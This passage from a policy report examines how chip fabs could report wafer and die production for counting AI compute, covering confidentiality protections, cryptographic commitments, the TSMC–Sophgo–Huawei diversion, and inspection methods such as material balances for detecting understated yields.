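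Answers were due by 8 November, and the Bureau of Industry and Security estimated in *Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021) that each would take about four hours. Answering was voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that the government might use the Defense Production Act to compel companies that did not respond. Kim and Kwon note in *Consider the scope of submissions from overseas companies such as TSMC* that the US government had already used the act in 2011 for a survey of foreign-made hardware and software.

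SupplyChainBrain's *Top Global Chipmakers Resist Biden Bid for Supply Chain Data* (2021) reported that the objections came mainly from Taiwan and South Korea. TSMC's general counsel, Sylvia Fang, said the company "absolutely will not hand over sensitive information, particularly client data". Taiwan's economics ministry said chipmakers would not provide trade secrets without their customers' consent, and South Korea's trade ministry expressed concern about the scope of the request. A leading opposition lawmaker in Taiwan asked whether TSMC could stay competitive if it supplied everything. One investor petitioned a Taiwanese court to stop TSMC from giving customers' names to foreign governments.

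By the deadline, every major chipmaker had promised to comply, according to Bloomberg's *All major chipmakers pledge to give U.S. requested data*. TSMC submitted no customer-specific data. Samsung also left out customer information, citing its contracts and a consultation with the Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo still wanted to know where the chips were going and whether anyone was hoarding them, but said she hoped not to need the Defense Production Act. South Korea's trade minister flew to Washington, where Kim and Kwon expected him to explain why Korean companies could not include trade secrets.

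The Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022) reported more than 150 responses and described their quality as high, although officials were following up with companies whose answers lacked detail. Commerce published medians and general findings. For example, buyers' median inventory of the hardest-to-get chips fell from 40 days in 2019 to less than five days in 2021.

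Commerce could therefore diagnose a shortage without knowing who TSMC's customers were. Counting compute without that information is harder. Officials can calculate the national total without buyers' names, but they have to know who designed each product to identify which product codes are accelerators.

### The 2023 subsidy applications

The second dispute was about yields. In March 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the CHIPS Act subsidy programme for Commerce, published guidance on the financial forecasts applicants should submit. Korean chipmakers took it as a demand for business secrets. KED Global's *Samsung, SK Hynix asked to swallow tough pill over US CHIPS Act* (2023) listed wafer numbers, operating rates, yields and chip prices among the required data, and quoted a Korean executive who thought Intel would also find some requirements hard to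 accept.

NIST's *Pre-Application Financial Model White Paper* (2023), written for companies seeking CHIPS Act funding, included a sample spreadsheet with fields for monthly wafer capacity and unit price. Applicants did not have to use the spreadsheet, and the paper listed yields only as something their written explanation "may include". NIST's *Guiding Principles for Full Application Financial Model* (2023) gave a more detailed example, with separate capacity, price, utilization and yield assumptions for 5-, 7- and 9-nanometre wafers, and suggested that applicants could also split revenue by customer. Applicants were "not bound" to follow these suggestions either. According to *CHIPS Act Update* (2023), a summary by the law firm Gibson Dunn, the only compulsory templates covered the sources and uses of funds and the size of the request.

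Still, the choice was not entirely free, because NIST warned that applications without enough detail could face delays. Officials needed to see the assumptions behind each project's forecast cash flows to judge whether the forecast was realistic. Under the NIST *Notice of Funding Opportunity CHIPS Incentives Program Commercial Fabrication Facilities*, they would use those cash flows to help set the size of the award, and companies that received more than $150 million would have to share some of any returns far above the forecast. A company that forecast a low yield might have obtained a larger subsidy than it needed, although it could then have had to share more of its returns if the real yield was higher.

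TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, called some of the conditions "unacceptable", but reports differ on which ones. *TSMC grapples with securing US funding while guarding trade secrets* (FTV News, 2023) linked the remark to the disclosure of unit prices and capacity. *TSMC wants $15 billion in government aid for its U.S. chips plant* (Gordon, 2023) linked it to profit sharing, and also quoted a complaint from South Korea's trade ministry that the conditions would "violate companies' management and technology rights".

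TSMC applied anyway, and Liu welcomed the Department of Commerce's proposed award for its Arizona plant. Samsung and Micron also accepted subsidies. The applications are confidential, so outsiders don't know whether these companies supplied yields by product or something vaguer. Commerce seems to have kept asking for yields. NIST's *NOFO2 Financial Model Template Instructions*, written for a later round of funding, include a field for percentage yield beside capacity, utilization and selling price.

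This precedent is weaker than it looks for a production return. Applicants were forecasting yields for fabs that mostly did not exist yet, and they received billions of dollars. A fab that files the specimen return would report its actual yields from the previous quarter without compensation.

### Design files and customer contracts

A foundry also holds its customers' secrets. The most valuable is the design file, which contains the chip's layout. In its January 2025 rule on foundries, BIS wrote that it "understands that contractual arrangements could prohibit foundries from analyzing" such files, even when the foundry packages and tests the chip itself. BIS did not say how common these contracts are.

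Counting AI compute requires each chip's total processing performance (TPP), which a foundry may be unable to calculate without the design file. In comments on the AI Diffusion Rule, the Semiconductor Industry Association said that foundries can't rely on specifications from designers that BIS has not approved, and would have no other information to calculate TPP from. The association has an interest in lighter rules, but its point is consistent with BIS's own finding.

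The specimen return avoids this problem by having the designer supply the TPP. If the designer sent it directly to the government, the foundry would never need to open the design file, and the designer would learn nothing about the foundry's other customers.

Contracts that protect customers' names and orders are probably a smaller obstacle. Confidentiality agreements commonly allow a company to disclose what the law requires. Samsung could cite its contracts in 2021 because the request was voluntary. A legal duty to disclose would remove that excuse, and some foundries might prefer such a duty because they could tell customers they had no choice.

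### The industry's case and the government's reply

Chipmakers have a good case for keeping yields and customers secret, because a leak would help rivals immediately and could not be undone. The case is weaker for total wafer output, which outsiders such as Epoch AI can already estimate fairly well from TSMC's published revenue.

Companies also fear that officials will misread the data they receive. The Semiconductor Industry Association warned that under the AI Diffusion Rule, the same wafers and dies would count against national limits repeatedly as they moved between countries for processing. It also objected to the record-keeping and doubted that BIS had the staff to enforce the rule. BIS has since removed the rule's worldwide licence requirement, but officials could make a similar error with production returns if they added up wafers, dies and finished accelerators as if they were different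 products.

Officials reply that asking companies to volunteer the information doesn't work. According to Bloomberg, Raimondo's team spent months trying to find out how companies allocated their chips, and some chipmakers refused to tell them. NIST's *Handling of Confidential Information* cites Commerce's "long and successful track record" of keeping data secret and several laws that punish or prevent disclosure. The 2021 results offer only limited support for this. Commerce published nothing that identified a chipmaker's customers, but the two biggest foreign chipmakers had withheld those names.

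### What the law protects

Under the Trade Secrets Act, federal employees who disclose a company's trade secrets or confidential statistics without authorization can lose their jobs and face fines or prison. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) normally lets the public request government records, but its Exemption 4 exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information from release, and Exemption 3 does the same for anything that another statute protects. One such statute is the CHIPS Act, which forbids the government to publish applicants' information, with a few exceptions such as legal proceedings.

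A production return would need similar protection from the law that authorized it. The Export Control Reform Act already bars officials from publicly releasing information that companies submit under its reporting requirements, unless the Commerce Secretary decides that release is in the national interest. This should cover the foundry reports under section 743.9. Section 705 of the DPA protects survey answers if the company asks for confidential treatment, unless the President finds that withholding them is contrary to the interest of national defence. An official who wilfully breaks the DPA rule faces up to a year in prison.

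These protections have gaps. The executive branch decides when the exception in each statute applies, and congressional committees can obtain export-control data. NIST may also share CHIPS applicants' data with the Departments of State, Defense, Homeland Security and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence, and contractors who have signed confidentiality agreements. Each recipient has legal duties, but every additional copy increases the risk that hackers will obtain the data.

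Clerical mistakes can also expose confidential data. When BIS invited comments on its foundry rule, it said it would publish any file whose name did not begin with "BC", for business confidential, or "P", for public. It also encouraged companies to scan a paper copy of the public version, because readers can sometimes recover blacked-out text from a digital file. A production return should be confidential by default, so that a company doesn't lose protection by misnaming a file.

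Protection is weakest when the data is shared with foreign governments. A statute or an international agreement could give US officials the legal authority they would need to send it abroad. After that, American criminal law would give the company little practical protection against a leak by a foreign official, and the company would depend on the other country's law and goodwill. For TSMC and Samsung, even reporting to the United States would mean giving data such as yields to a foreign government. Since August 2025 that government has also held a stake of about 10% in Intel, which competes with both of them for foundry customers.

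### Why a national total can expose one company

Governments usually protect business data by publishing only totals, which works when many companies contribute but may not when few do. Suppose three onshore fabs start accelerator wafers in a quarter, 27,000 at Fab A, 2,000 at Fab B and 1,000 at Fab C, and the government publishes the total of 30,000. Fab B can subtract its own 2,000 and learn that the other two started 28,000 together. Even if it knows nothing about Fab C, it can estimate Fab A's figure as 28,000, which is less than 4% too high. With only two fabs, Fab B would know Fab A's figure exactly.

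Statistical agencies test for this with the p-per-cent rule. They subtract the two largest contributions from the total and compare the remainder with the largest. Here the remainder is 1,000 wafers, or 3.7% of Fab A's figure. An agency that required at least 10% would withhold the total. It would also have to withhold some related figures. If it published 90,000 starts for all advanced chips and 60,000 for advanced chips other than accelerators, anyone could subtract to recover the withheld total of 30,000.

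The problem is worse in the United States than in this example, because the country has only one known volume producer of such dies, TSMC Arizona. A national total would reveal TSMC's figure, and in a quarter when Nvidia was the only designer ordering accelerator dies there, it would also reveal the size of Nvidia's order. The OECD has a milder version of the problem with its fab database, because its agreements with data providers forbid it to reveal figures for individual companies. This limits how finely it can divide the data by economy.

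### How the industry's own statistics ended

Chipmakers once voluntarily pooled their production data through a programme called Semiconductor International Capacity Statistics (SICAS), and the Semiconductor Industry Association published quarterly totals. SICAS separated capacity from wafer starts, which many later sources fail to do. For the second quarter of 2006, Semiconductor Digest (2006) reported capacity of about 1.74 million wafers a week, in 8-inch equivalents, and starts of 1.59 million, or 91% of capacity.

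TSMC, its smaller Taiwanese rival UMC and the memory maker Nanya left the programme in 2011. TSMC told EE Times that it considered detailed capacity data, such as capacity by process generation, trade secrets. UMC left after TSMC because it would have been the only Taiwanese foundry still in the survey, and the results "would have reflected a data pool of one".

SICAS covered 88% of world capacity when the association began publishing it in the 1990s and 70% just before the Taiwanese companies left. Their withdrawal reduced coverage to 57%, and the association discontinued the report from the first quarter of 2012. Jewell (2014) wrote in *Semiconductor Capacity Utilization Rising* that there had been no reliable global capacity data since.

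Design & Reuse's *IC capacity utilization declined in 3Q 2011* (2011) describes how analysts partly made up for the reduced SICAS total by adding the wafer capacity that TSMC and UMC still published in their financial reports. Analysts can also subtract published figures from a total, so a company that publishes its own figures makes its competitors' figures easier to deduce.

The programme depended on its largest members, who had the most to lose from it, so a reporting duty would have to be compulsory. Voluntary pools can still work for less sensitive data. SEMI, an industry association, runs several for chipmaking materials and equipment, mostly covering revenue or units by region.

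### Delay and bands

Delaying publication hides current plans and sales without making the figures less accurate. The fab would still need to report to the government promptly, because officials would otherwise lose the early notice that makes wafer records useful. SICAS published its report for the last quarter of 2011 at the end of February 2012, but that two-month delay was evidently not enough to satisfy TSMC. A one-year delay would protect most product launches, though perhaps not yields, because a mature process may change little in that time. It would also leave the public with outdated figures. If output grew by a factor of 2.5 each year, as worldwide sales of AI compute have, a year-old figure would be only 40% of the current rate.

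A band replaces an exact figure with a range. If a fab reported "8,000 to 12,000 wafers a month" and the government used the midpoint, its estimate could be 17% too low or 25% too high. With a dozen fabs, such errors would partly cancel out, but with only one, the national total would be off by the same percentage. Bands also reveal when a fab's output crosses from one range into the next. For years, the US Census Bureau's *County Business Patterns* gave a range of employee numbers where an exact count would have exposed one employer. The government should likewise collect exact figures from fabs and use bands only for publication.

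### Independent auditors

An auditor could examine the fab's records on site and give the government only the figures it needs, such as working dies by product code. Yields, scrap and lot histories would stay at the fab. The figures would lose no accuracy if the auditor did the work properly. Financial audits work similarly, and NIST already lets outside contractors with confidentiality agreements handle CHIPS applications.

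The government would have to trust an auditor whom the fab might be paying, and few people understand both advanced fabs and auditing. Those who do may also work for the fab's competitors. A sensible rule would let the government choose the auditor, make the fab pay, and bar the auditor from working for rival chipmakers for a few years. Auditing doesn't solve the small-numbers problem, because a certified total that covers only one fab still reveals that fab's output.

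### Sealed commitments

A cryptographic commitment lets a fab keep a production record secret and still prove later that it hasn't changed the record. The fab adds a long random number to the record and puts both through a hash function, a formula that turns any file into a short code. It gives the government the code and keeps the record. If an official later challenges the record, the fab hands over the record and the random number, and the official recomputes the code. If the fab has changed even one digit, the codes won't match. Without the random number, an official could hash every wafer count from zero to 100,000 in well under a second and see which one matched.

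The fab could seal a whole quarter's records under one code by hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one code is left. At 25 wafers per lot, a quarter with 30,000 wafer starts has 1,200 lots. The fab could then open any one lot by revealing its record and at most 11 other codes, while the other 1,199 lots stayed secret.

Another kind of commitment, named after the cryptographer Torben Pedersen, lets officials check sums without opening anything:

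C = gˣhʳ

Here x is the secret figure, r is a random number, and g and h are public values in a system where working backwards from C is not feasible. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their figures. In the specimen return, 40,000 wafers in process plus 30,000 started equals 1,500 scrapped plus 28,500 finished plus 40,000 still in process. The government could multiply the first two commitments and divide by the other three. If the figures balance, the x terms cancel and only a power of h remains. The fab would prove this by revealing the combined random number, so the government would learn that the wafers add up without learning any of the five quantities. The fab would also need to use standard methods to prove that no entry is negative.

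Cryptographic commitments hide a fab's records until someone opens them, without making the records less accurate, but they don't provide a national total. For that, the fab would still have to disclose its number of working dies and commit only to the supporting detail. A commitment also can't show that a record was true when the fab sealed it. The technique is mature, and web browsers rely on public logs built from paired hashes to detect fraudulent website certificates. No government is known to have used it for fab records.

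### Joint computation on encrypted data

Several companies can also compute a total without showing their figures to anyone, including the government. In the simplest version, each fab splits its figure into random shares and sends one to each of three servers run by different organisations. The table uses the three fabs from the earlier example and drops any multiple of 100,000 from each sum.

| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Sum |
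|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fab A | 61,000 | 48,000 | 18,000 | 27,000 |
| Fab B | 35,000 | 90,000 | 77,000 | 2,000 |
| Fab C | 12,000 | 56,000 | 33,000 | 1,000 |
| Total | 8,000 | 94,000 | 28,000 | 30,000 |

Each server receives only random-looking numbers and publishes only its column total. The three column totals give 30,000, the exact answer. The figures stay secret unless all three servers collude.

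This method has worked outside the chip industry. Danish farmers used a version in 2008 to trade sugar-beet contracts without revealing their bids, and employers in Boston have used one to compare men's and women's pay. But it protects only the inputs, so Fab B can still subtract its 2,000 from the published total. It also doesn't help in a country with one relevant fab, where the total is that fab's own figure. A fab could also enter a false figure, which would be harder to notice because nobody else sees it.

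Joint computation would be more useful for combining data from foundries and designers. The foundry would enter the number of working dies for each product code, the designers would enter the TPP per die, and the servers would multiply the two figures for each code and add up the results. The government would receive total TPP without seeing any company's yields, orders or designs. Multiplication requires a more complicated exchange between the servers than addition does, but they could easily handle a few hundred product codes.

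A government counting production at its own fabs probably doesn't need cryptographic methods. A small office could hold the exact figures under strict legal protection and publish them after a delay, as ranges. This would be cheaper and would make errors easier to find. Cryptographic methods are more attractive when the figures have to go to a foreign government, because a company can't rely on its own country's courts to punish a leak there.

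## Finding errors and false entries in fab records

Confidentiality rules and sealed commitments protect a record but don't make it accurate. A government that receives production returns needs to find the wrong entries and work out which are mistakes and which are lies. This is hard because an honest mistake can make as many chips seem to disappear as a serious fraud.

### Mistakes that look like missing chips

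Differing definitions of yield probably cause the largest honest errors. The fab in the specimen return has a die yield of 70%. If its engineers counted only full-grade dies, they would report 49%. If they counted dies on wafers lost during processing as failures, they would report 66.5%. An official who mistook 66.5% for the die yield would calculate about 404,000 working dies a month instead of 425,600, and about 10,000 accelerators would seem to be missing. Officials can mostly prevent this by asking for counts of dies instead of percentages.

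Stored dies cause a similar problem. The specimen fab's stock grew by 26,800 dies in one quarter, enough for about 12,700 accelerators. Anyone who compared output with shipments but ignored the stock would think those dies were missing. Engineering wafers can have the same effect. If 300 of a fab's 10,000 monthly starts are for tests, and the fab counts them as starts but not as finished wafers, 3% of its wafers will seem to be missing each month.

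A designer may also rename a chip between wafer start and sale, or use one die in two products, as Huawei did with the Ascend 910B and 910C. Some dies then seem to be missing under one name and in surplus under the other. Officials can check for this by adding up the dies across all products that use them.

Some errors occur because figures are late. A die that failed its first test may pass a second one after the fab has filed its return, or a packaging firm may send a batch back. These errors usually reverse, so dies missing in March appear in April. An error of definition doesn't reverse, but the fab can point to a written procedure that explains it, and the ratio between the two figures stays about the same. An inspection is warranted when a gap never reverses and nobody can explain it.

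### What a false yield could hide

A fab could hide working dies by understating its die yield or by recording good dies or whole wafers as scrap. Either lie lowers the compute count. A false customer name leaves the count correct but credits the chips to the wrong company. A false product name can be worse, because an accelerator listed as a phone processor drops out of the AI total.

Falsely reporting a slightly lower yield would hide a lot of compute. The example fab starts 10,000 wafers a month and tests 608,000 dies. If it reported a yield of 65% instead of the true 70%, it would conceal 30,400 working dies. At two dies per accelerator and a 95% packaging yield, these would make 14,440 accelerators. At 32,000 TPP each, the accelerators would total 462 million TPP.

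The US rule of November 2026 sets a threshold of 12 million TPP for data centres serving Chinese companies. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold can apply to several linked data centres as well as to one. Although the rule concerns who uses the chips rather than hidden production, it shows how much compute the US government considers significant. The false yield would conceal 38 times that amount every month. Even if each accelerator had only 4,800 TPP, the level at which a data-centre chip becomes controlled, the hidden chips would total almost six times the threshold.

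To hide 12 million TPP, the fab would need to conceal 375 accelerators, or about 790 working dies. That is 0.13 percentage points of die yield, or the output of 18 finished wafers. Officials couldn't find a lie that small by studying yield figures, because real yields can easily move by more than that from week to week.

However, a fab can't do much with hidden dies unless other companies package them, supply the HBM and buy the finished product. Each of those companies keeps its own records.

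### How TSMC-made dies reached Huawei

The best-known false entry in a foundry's order book misstated the customer. According to a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2026), the Chinese chip designer Sophgo ordered wafers from TSMC in 2023 and 2024 as if for its own products and diverted them to Huawei, which TSMC says it has not supplied since mid-September 2020. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* valued these 7-nanometre wafers at about $500 million.

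Nobody has published an official count of the dies. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* cites the think tank CSIS, which heard from government officials that TSMC had made more than 2 million. Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025), a Reuters story, reports that Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, estimated nearly 3 million. Patel and colleagues put the number above 2.9 million. These figures are compatible, since the officials gave only a minimum. They also fit the value of the order. At an assumed $10,000 per wafer, $500 million would buy 50,000 wafers, and 2.9 million dies would require 58 good ones from each, which is plausible for a large die on a mature process.

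TSMC has not published its records of these orders. If the committee's account is right, the records would have listed the correct number of wafers and dies, with Sophgo as the customer. A government that used them to add up TSMC's output would have had an accurate total but no sign that any of it was for Huawei.

In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a finished Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC. TSMC informed the US authorities after learning of the finding (Bicheno, 2024, *TSMC panics after being identified as the maker of new Huawei chip*). The die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo. Establishing the connection required both the finished product and the foundry's order.

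TSMC then suspended shipments to Sophgo, which denied having any business relationship with Huawei. In November the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China any chips at 7 nanometres or below that could be used for AI. In January 2025 it put Sophgo on the same restricted trade list as Huawei, and BIS issued its foundry rule. Claims Journal reported in April that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, because the law allows a fine of twice the value of the transactions. SemiAnalysis wrote that TSMC "is being fined", but in August 2026 the House committee still described the penalty as potential.

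None of this recovered the dies. A year after the first discovery, Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TechInsights had found TSMC dies in several samples of the newer Ascend 910C. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei has also had TSMC make server processors and, through shell companies, networking chips.

A production record can therefore count wafers accurately and still name the wrong customer, and recounting the wafers would not reveal the error. Checking the chip's design might have revealed it. Heim argued that TSMC should not have made this chip for any company headquartered in China, because it was designed for AI. But CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* explains that fabs had relied on customers' own statements about performance and found it hard to tell when those statements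 were false.

The scale of the diversion also made it easier to detect by teardown. According to SemiAnalysis, every 910B and 910C that the US government, TechInsights and others obtained contained TSMC dies, so opening one was enough. If only 1% of the chips on the market contained diverted dies, researchers would have to open about 300 chips to have a 95% chance of finding one that did.

### The 2026 dispute over foundry checks

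The foundry rule was meant to prevent a repeat, but by 2026 members of Congress from both parties doubted that it still had legal force. In a letter of 17 July, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, pointed out that the licence requirement behind the rule's presumption came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had said in May 2025 it would not enforce (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She argued that foundries could once again make advanced chips for unvetted intermediaries in third countries, and asked BIS for all the quarterly reports that foundries had filed under section 743.9 since May 2025, along with their customer vetting forms.

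BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 that sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need a licence. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, objected that front companies could still order custom chips from a foundry. Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026) reported that a Republican and a Democratic senator then asked BIS to deal with custom orders directly.

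On 6 August John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee, asked BIS to confirm that the foundry rule remained in effect and to provide a briefing by the end of the month on any diversion caused by foundries ignoring it. Alper reported for Reuters that Commerce, TSMC, Huawei and Sophgo did not respond to requests for comment. Moolenaar wrote that, to the committee's knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had followed the rule throughout, so the dispute was about whether they had to follow it. Neither letter identifies a second case like Sophgo's.

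BIS's new rule took effect on 19 November. It kept the foundry presumption and made it harder to overcome. Another Reuters story, *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (The Straits Times, 2026), reported the next day that TSMC had told staff to halt affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtained a US licence. Chinese designers would generally have to use 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without HBM or advanced packaging. The Financial Times had reported that Samsung was also pausing some shipments. TSMC said it would comply with the new rules and declined to comment on rumours.

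The halt should affect China's AI chip supply, because some Chinese AI chip designers had still been using TSMC's 7-nanometre process until then, according to a Reuters source. It will also affect TSMC's records. An advanced wafer can take 20 weeks to finish, so some wafers in the halted orders may have entered production in July. The records will list these wafers as on hold, stored or scrapped, which will leave a gap between July's starts and December's shipments even if every entry is correct.

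TSMC's guidance also calls for closer checks on customers' locations, parent companies, major shareholders, packaging firms and shipping routes, including for orders placed through intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe and Japan. The checks on packaging firms and shipping routes may be the most useful. Sophgo was openly a Chinese company with its own business, so checking its location would have revealed nothing new. But whoever assembled the Ascend 910B had both TSMC's dies and Huawei's product on site, so a check on the packaging firm could have revealed the connection.

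### Checking the fab against other records

Inspectors can begin by comparing a fab's production records with its purchases of blank wafers. A few companies supply most of the world's 12-inch blanks, and their invoices show how many each fab received. After adjusting for changes in the fab's stock of blanks, its purchases should equal its production starts plus test wafers, though only approximately, because fabs polish some test wafers and use them again. The check could therefore uncover large undeclared production, but not a false product name, because phone processors and accelerators are made on the same blanks.

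The logs of the exposure tools, the machines that project each layer's pattern onto the wafer, are more precise. They can show which wafer each machine exposed and which mask it used. Each mask belongs to one design, so the logs link a wafer to a product whatever name the fab puts in its return. An advanced wafer is exposed dozens of times, usually on several machines, so anyone removing it from the records would have to change all those entries and the lot history. Even without wafer numbers, the logs set an upper limit on the number of finished wafers. Every finished wafer must have been exposed at least once with every mask, and rework can only add exposures, so there can't be more finished wafers than exposures with the least-used mask.

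Inspectors can check the yield by comparing the fab's test maps with the copies that the designer and the packaging firm hold. A fab that understated its yield would need to give the government a different map from the one it gave the packaging firm, because the packaging firm would not package good dies marked as failed.

If the packaging firm is part of the scheme, inspectors have to look at the dies. Before a plant cuts a wafer, it usually mounts it on adhesive film, and a machine later picks off the good dies and leaves the failed ones. At a 70% yield, about 19 of the 64 dies should remain on the film, but a map falsified to show 65% would list about 22 failures. An inspector could choose 20 recorded failures at random and ask to see them. Since one in seven recorded failures would be false, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the 20 would be missing or would turn out to work.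 A missing die is harder to explain than a working one, which proves little by itself because testers sometimes reject good dies. The plant has to keep the film until the inspector has made the selection.

Comparing yields across products from the same line is a much weaker check. If a fab understated the accelerator's yield by five points, the implied yield for a 100 mm² phone processor would fall by less than one point. An inspector would have to know the phone processor's yield to within a fraction of a point to notice the lie, and other differences between the two products may shift the yield by that much.

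Scrap entries are easier to check because an inspector can read the identifier on a scrapped wafer, compare it with the entry and watch the fab crush the wafer. The example fab scraps about 500 wafers a month. If it added 18 good wafers to the scrap list, enough for 12 million TPP, an inspector who asked to see 80 wafers chosen at random from the list would have a 95% chance of picking at least one of the 18 missing wafers. Broken wafers may have lost their identifiers, so the fab should photograph them and keep the pieces.

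A fab's shipment records should match the packaging firm's receipts almost exactly once both use the same unit and allow for goods in transit. The US government can obtain the export declaration for dies that TSMC Arizona sends to Taiwan, but it would need cooperation from Taiwan or the packaging firm to see the receipt.

Officials can also compare HBM deliveries with the declared number of accelerators. If each accelerator needs eight stacks, the packages made from the hidden dies in the example would use 121,600 stacks a month, about 8% more than the declared production would need. Stockpiling can easily hide a difference of that size. Patel and colleagues report that Samsung sent 7 million stacks to China in the month or so between the announcement of US controls in December 2024 and their enforcement. That is enough for about 875,000 accelerators, so officials could infer very little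 about production at the time from that month's deliveries. Patel and colleagues also describe suppliers that shipped HBM to China attached to non-functional chips, which a count of loose stacks would have missed.

### The material-balance test

Nuclear inspectors have long experience of checking declared quantities. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how states declare the amounts and locations of their nuclear material and how international inspectors check these accounts through measurement and surveillance on site. The calculation behind the accounts is a balance over a fixed period:

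Unaccounted-for quantity = opening inventory + inputs − outputs − closing inventory

If nothing is missing and every measurement is perfect, the result is zero. Real measurements have errors, so inspectors compare the result with the error they would expect if the plant's operators were honest.

Applying this to a fab means balancing every die the fab tested, because a balance of working dies alone would not reveal a false yield. If the specimen fab understated its yield by five points for a quarter and secretly shipped the 91,200 hidden dies, its reported working dies and reported shipments would both fall by that number, and the records would still balance. Inspectors themselves therefore have to count the failed dies, both in the scrap and on stored wafers.

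| Dies in one quarter | Honest return | Yield understated by five points | Assumed standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock of working dies | +60,000 | +60,000 | 0.5% |
| Dies tested | +1,824,000 | +1,824,000 | None |
| Declared shipments | −1,250,000 | −1,158,800 | 0.1% |
| Failed dies that inspectors find | −547,200 | −547,200 | 1% |
| Closing stock of working dies | −86,800 | −86,800 | 0.5% |
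| Unaccounted-for quantity | 0 | 91,200 | About 5,600 dies |

The error in the last row is the square root of the sum of the squared errors above it, which assumes that those errors are independent. Almost all of the combined error comes from the count of failed dies. The gap of 91,200 dies is 16 times the expected error, so an inspector would not attribute it to chance.

If inspectors accept a false alarm in 5% of honest quarters and want a 95% chance of detecting a real loss, the smallest loss they can detect is about 3.3 times the standard error. Here that loss is about 18,500 dies, or one point of yield. Adding up the balances over a year would let them detect an understatement of about half a point, because over four quarters a persistent loss grows fourfold while independent errors only double. This wouldn't work if their own count was always wrong in the same direction, because that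 error would grow as fast as the loss.

Baker found that the strongest nuclear inspection systems had no known major failures, but that an earlier system, which focused on declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. A balance of dies has a similar weakness, because it starts with the dies that the fab says it tested. To find wafers missing from the return, inspectors need the exposure logs and the invoices for blank wafers.

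### How small a gap each check could reveal

The table gives rough detection limits for the example fab. The percentages are assumed values for the smallest gap that would stand out from ordinary discrepancies, and the sample sizes give a 95% chance of detection. All rows cover one month except the material balance, which covers a quarter.

| Check | What it could reveal | Smallest detectable gap | Accelerators | Multiple of 12 million TPP |
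|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM deliveries, with stocks known | Undeclared accelerators | 5% of accelerators | 10,100 | 27 |
| Material balance | Understated yield | 18,500 dies | 8,800 | 23 |
| Blank wafers bought | Undeclared starts | 3%, or 300 wafers | 6,100 | 16 |
| Packaging firms' receipts | Undeclared shipments | 0.3%, or 1,300 dies | 600 | 1.6 |
| Exposure logs | Undeclared starts, false product | 0.2%, or 20 wafers | 400 | 1.1 |
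| 80 scrapped wafers, chosen at random | Good wafers recorded as scrap | 18 wafers | 380 | 1 |
| 700 failed dies, chosen at random | Understated yield | 790 dies | 375 | 1 |

A fab that understates its yield by five percentage points hides 14,440 accelerators a month, enough that inspectors could detect it by checking failed dies, the material balance or HBM deliveries. Checking blank wafers and exposure logs would not help, because the fab reports the correct number of wafers.

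Random samples are good at detecting small frauds. A monthly sample of 700 dies, or 0.4% of those that failed, could reveal a gap as small as the US threshold. A fab that hid half as much would face a 78% chance of detection each month and would almost certainly be caught within a year. The aggregate checks are far less sensitive, but they need little access to the fab, so a government could use them to decide where to send inspectors.

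These limits apply to false quantities. The Sophgo orders would probably have passed every check on production because, as far as anyone knows, TSMC made the dies it recorded and sent them where its customer asked. Inspectors could find a false customer only by following the dies to the packaging plant to see what it was building, or by buying finished accelerators and opening them.

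## Using fab records in international declarations

A government can order fabs on its own territory to open their records and admit inspectors, but it needs another country's consent to examine fabs there. Arms-control agreements usually handle this through declarations, which are formal statements of production or holdings that each state makes to the others, along with some right to check them. Chip companies would file returns with their own national authority rather than with foreign governments, and the authority would submit the totals.

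The table shows what a declaration might contain for a country whose only advanced fab is the one in the specimen return. The capacity figure is based on the assumption that the fab runs at 88% of capacity.

| Declared item | Specimen entry for one quarter | Fab records that support it | What the records leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabs | One, 4-nanometre | Lot histories, exposure logs | Any fab the state doesn't declare |
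| Capacity | 11,400 wafers a month | Exposure logs | Equipment in storage |
| AI dies produced | 1,276,800 | Die test maps | TPP, which the designer supplies |
| Transfers abroad | 1,150,000 dies to Taiwan | Shipping records and invoices | Where the finished accelerators go |
| Holdings | Accelerators at each site | None, except for 86,800 dies in stock | Nearly everything |

Fab records provide good evidence of a party's declared production but very little evidence of its declared holdings. How much that matters depends on what the parties have promised each other.

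### National totals or the location of every chip

Some agreements would need only totals. Suppose two countries each promise to make no more than 5 million H100-equivalents of AI chips a year. If one secretly made another 100,000, it would exceed the limit by 2%, barely changing the balance between them. A material balance at the example fab could detect about 18,000 hidden H100-equivalents a quarter, so fab records are accurate enough for this kind of agreement.

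Limits on how people use chips are much more demanding. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a draft treaty that would ban large AI training runs. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a long halt to the development of AI that surpasses humans. Their draft would require any connected group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of compute to be in a declared facility open to inspection. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000.

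One finished wafer from the example fab holds about 45 working dies, enough for almost three groups of that size. No production count could be accurate enough to rule out a hidden group in a country, so inspectors would have to search for the chips directly.

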